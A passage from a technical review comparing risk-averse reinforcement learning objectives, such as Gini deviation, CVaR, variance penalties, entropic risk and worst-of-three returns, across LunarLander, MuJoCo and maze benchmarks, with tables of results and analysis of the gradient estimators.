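In LunarLander, agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semi-standard deviation landed on the left more than 80 per cent of the time, with slightly higher rates for CVaR deviation and mean deviation. The inter-quantile range gave lower returns and fewer left landings. With standard deviation and mean-median deviation, the left-landing rate stayed below 60 per cent, close to that of an agent with no preference for either side.

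These failures are the most useful results in the study, because each failed measure is nearly equivalent to one that succeeded. If landings on both sides earned the same on average, the symmetric noise would make standard deviation a fixed multiple of semi-standard deviation, and mean-median deviation equal to mean deviation. Within each pair, the learning rates were the same and the penalties for landing on the right were almost the same (40 and 42 points in one pair, 48 for both measures in the other). Crashes make the returns lopsided, so the match is not exact, but the difference in results probably comes mostly from the estimators.

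Standard deviation probably did poorly because its estimate, again, uses the uncentred square of the return, which the estimate for semi-standard deviation avoids. The result for mean-median deviation is harder to explain. Its estimate adds the constant $m-b$ to every weight. If half of 30 runs land on the right, that constant is typically around −170, while the average distance from the median is 40, so it adds a lot of noise. But the Gini estimate contains a similar constant and still worked.

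The ranking on InvertedPendulum was similar. Agents trained with the same four measures earned comparable returns and avoided the noisy region, though those using Gini deviation were slightly slower to do so. Agents using the inter-quantile range reached the same result late. Results with standard deviation fluctuated. Agents using mean-median deviation earned high returns quickly but did not become clearly risk-averse, which is consistent with the penalty having little effect.

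The noise in HalfCheetah was stronger than in 2023, with a standard deviation of 50 per step instead of 10, and the noisy region began at −0.5 instead of −3. The variance and semi-variance penalties failed. The other seven penalties all gave higher returns than plain PPO and less time in the noisy region. Penalising the inter-quantile range kept the agent out of the region best, followed by Gini deviation and CVaR deviation. CVaR deviation had the highest average return, but the differences in return between the seven were not significant.

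Surprisingly, the agent penalised for variability achieved a higher average return than PPO, which optimises only average return. Luo and colleagues conclude that penalising variability improved learning in this task. A plausible explanation is that the penalty gave the agent less noisy data. A robot that runs into the noisy region for 100 steps adds noise with a standard deviation of 500 to its return, which makes it harder for PPO to learn which leg movements increase speed. PPO has no reason to leave the region because the noise has mean zero. A penalised agent leaves early and then learns to run where rewards are reliable. Comparing the PPO seeds in which the robot ran away from the noise with those in which it ran into it would test this explanation, but the study does not report them separately.

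There is also some doubt about what the agents learned. Luo and Delage left HalfCheetah out of their own experiments because they saw policies earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. The 2025 study counts such a policy as risk-averse as long as it stays to the right of −0.5.

### CVaR from every trajectory

CVaR deviation succeeded, but Luo and Delage found that plain CVaR never learned a reasonable policy in their version of the maze, with $\alpha=0.1$ and batches of 20. The plain CVaR gradient uses only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs and gives each the weight $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$, where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the sample quantile. While more than that fraction of runs use up all their moves in the maze, the worst returns are all equal, so every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing.

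CVaR deviation with $\lambda$ below 1 keeps part of the mean, so while the tail is flat, its gradient is $(1-\lambda)\nabla J$ and the agent still learns to reach the goal, though more slowly than a risk-neutral agent would. Once failures no longer fill the worst fifth of runs, the tail term starts to favour the quieter path.

Luo and Delage keep pure CVaR as the objective and change how the agent estimates its gradient. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$, so

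$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G]+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_\beta(G)\big]$$

has the same value for every $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The first term uses the plain gradient. The second uses a critic and works as follows:

1. The critic learns the quantiles of the remaining return from each state.
2. Each trajectory starts with a quantile level drawn at random between 0 and $\alpha$. The critic's value at that level is the target for the run.
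3. After each reward, the algorithm subtracts the reward from the target and looks up the level at which the next state's remaining return would supply the rest. A bad reward raises the level and a good one lowers it.
4. In the simplest version, an action at level $a$ gets a weight of $a$ if the outcome beats the critic's target and $-(1-a)$ if it falls short.

Every step of every trajectory now contributes. No one has proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start. Luo and Delage note that $\omega$ can shrink to zero during training, after which the method has the convergence properties of plain CVaR.

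In the maze, where the noise had a standard deviation of 30, the combined method quickly settled on the long path. Return capping, Mead and colleagues' method, earned high returns but did not choose the long path in every seed. In LunarLander, with $\alpha=0.2$, only the combined method approached a left-landing rate of 100 per cent, and it had the highest CVaR. In InvertedPendulum, plain CVaR avoided the noise but learned slowly. The combined method also avoided the noise and earned high returns.

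The LunarLander noise and episode length match those in the 2025 study, so the rate of nearly 100 per cent can be roughly compared with the rates above 80 per cent for Gini deviation and the other penalties tested with it. The batches and learning rates differed, however.

### Exponential utility

The entropic risk measure in rsEAC, the method of Granados and Pacheco, is close to a variance penalty when $\beta$ is small, but the two differ noticeably when returns are skewed. The entropic measure weights each run in proportion to $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is the run's return, so a negative $\beta$ gives more weight to worse runs without penalising better outcomes. A run that is 100 points worse than another gets 148 times the weight at $\beta=-0.05$ and 1.28 times the weight at $\beta=-0.0025$.

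This weighting makes learning fragile. In a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, the agent slipped in a random direction with probability 0.2 and lost 10 points if it fell. It took longer routes away from the edge when $\beta$ was moderately negative, and walked along the edge when $\beta$ was positive. At $\beta=-10$ the learned values grew extremely large and the agent could not reach its destination, even though the method stored a separate value for every state and action.

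To control the problem, rsEAC learns the logarithm of the exponential value and divides the gradient by a factor common to the batch. In the MuJoCo tasks it also clips the remaining exponent at 5, so the resulting weights differ by at most a factor of 148 between samples. In InvertedPendulum, with mild noise of standard deviation 1, rsEAC learned to enter the noisy region at $\beta=1$ and to avoid it at $\beta=-1$, with high returns in both cases, while R-AC learned poor policies. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their safeguards may not be enough in every setting and that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task. Like the weight on variance, $\beta$ has to change whenever the rewards change scale.

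### The worst of three returns

An offline method learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try anything new. Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, train a generative model to propose several actions in each state and a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns after each one. The agent then takes the action with the best score, and the same score guides training. In its exact form the score is

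$$(\delta+1)\int_0^1 q_u\,(1-u)^\delta\,du ,$$

where $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile of the predicted return and $\delta$ sets the degree of caution.

At $\delta=1$ the exact score is $J-D$, the average of the worse of two returns, though Kang and Kwon do not mention Gini deviation. At $\delta=2$, the value they use in almost every task, it is the average of the worst of three. They prove that the exact score never prefers a dominated distribution, whatever $\delta$ is. The agent uses a slightly different discrete version, which picks the same action in 96.9 per cent of states.

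That avoids the limit on how cautious a mean-Gini agent can safely be. On the short path with a goal reward of 20, the worst of three returns averages 1.9, compared with 5.3 for the worse of two. An agent with $\delta=2$ would therefore give up about 10 points of mean return to avoid the red cell. This is enough for it to take the 8-point detour in the layout of Mead and colleagues, which an agent using Gini deviation takes only if $\lambda$ is above 1.

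Kang and Kwon kept the rest of the method the same and compared this score with four others on three tasks in which a simulated robot must reach a goal in a maze. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the variance of the predicted returns in brackets, relative to using the plain mean.

| Task | Mean | CVaR | Exponential | Mean-variance | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, large maze | 77 (1.00) | 83 (0.95) | 79 (0.97) | 80 (0.94) | 87 (0.93) |
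| Ant, teleport maze | 38 (1.00) | 54 (1.08) | 44 (0.93) | 46 (0.90) | 71 (0.62) |
| Ant, exploratory data | 84 (1.00) | 2 (0.87) | 86 (0.72) | 85 (0.77) | 93 (0.66) |

The worst-of-three score won every comparison, although Kang and Kwon tuned the other risk-averse rules separately for each task. Mean-variance beat the plain mean by 1 to 8 points in every comparison. The agent computes the variance directly from the predicted distribution, so it doesn't have to multiply squared returns by the score function. This result supports the view that much of the trouble with variance in the earlier experiments came from estimating its gradient.

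CVaR probably collapsed to 2 per cent because of the flat tail again. When success is rare in the data, the worst outcomes of almost every action are failures, so CVaR gives no basis for choosing between them.

These numbers are weak evidence of how risky the agents are in use, because the variance is calculated from the critic's predictions on the training data. The aim was also different, since a robot that either reaches its goal or does not gains nothing from caution as such. The higher success rates therefore suggest that the penalty steers the robot away from actions whose good results in the data were due to luck. As in HalfCheetah, penalising spread raised the average where the plain average was hard to learn.

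### All spread or only bad outcomes

Good luck affects semi-variance and the other downside measures because they measure shortfalls from the mean, which good luck raises. In the earlier example, the red cell's best reward rises from 13 to 113. The table shows the short path's score under several objectives before and after this change. The long path scores 10 in every case.

| Objective | Before | After |
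|---|---|---|
| Variance, $\lambda=0.05$ | 4.2 | −131.8 |
| Semi-variance, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.2 | −96.6 |
| Semi-standard deviation, $\lambda=1$ | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Gini deviation, $\lambda=1$ | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| CVaR of the worst fifth | −2 | −2 |
| Exponential, $\beta=-0.1$ | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Worst of three | 1.9 | 8.3 |

A penalty on all spread makes sense for someone who must commit to a figure in advance and is worse off missing it in either direction. The maker of superconducting wire in the study by Panda and colleagues wants a steady current, and a transport planner may find an early arrival almost as awkward as a late one. A variance penalty represents this preference if its weight suits the units, but a Gini deviation penalty with $\lambda$ up to 1 does not, because a better outcome never lowers the score.

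That same property makes Gini deviation at $\lambda\le1$ a sound choice for someone who always prefers more reward to less, and rules out variance and semi-variance. Semi-standard deviation is also safe at $\lambda\le1$, but Luo and colleagues used weights of 1.2 and 1.3 for it in the maze. At those weights, an agent could turn down a chance of a prize with no risk of loss.

The choice among the remaining options then depends on how much protection the user needs against rare disasters. Gini deviation at $\lambda=1$ weights the worst outcomes at up to twice their probability, the expected worst of three returns at up to three times, CVaR of the worst fifth at five times, and CVaR of the worst twentieth at twenty times. With heavier weights, learning relies on fewer trajectories. In a batch of 20, CVaR of the worst twentieth depends on a single trajectory, so that much protection also requires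 larger batches or a critic that learns the whole return distribution.
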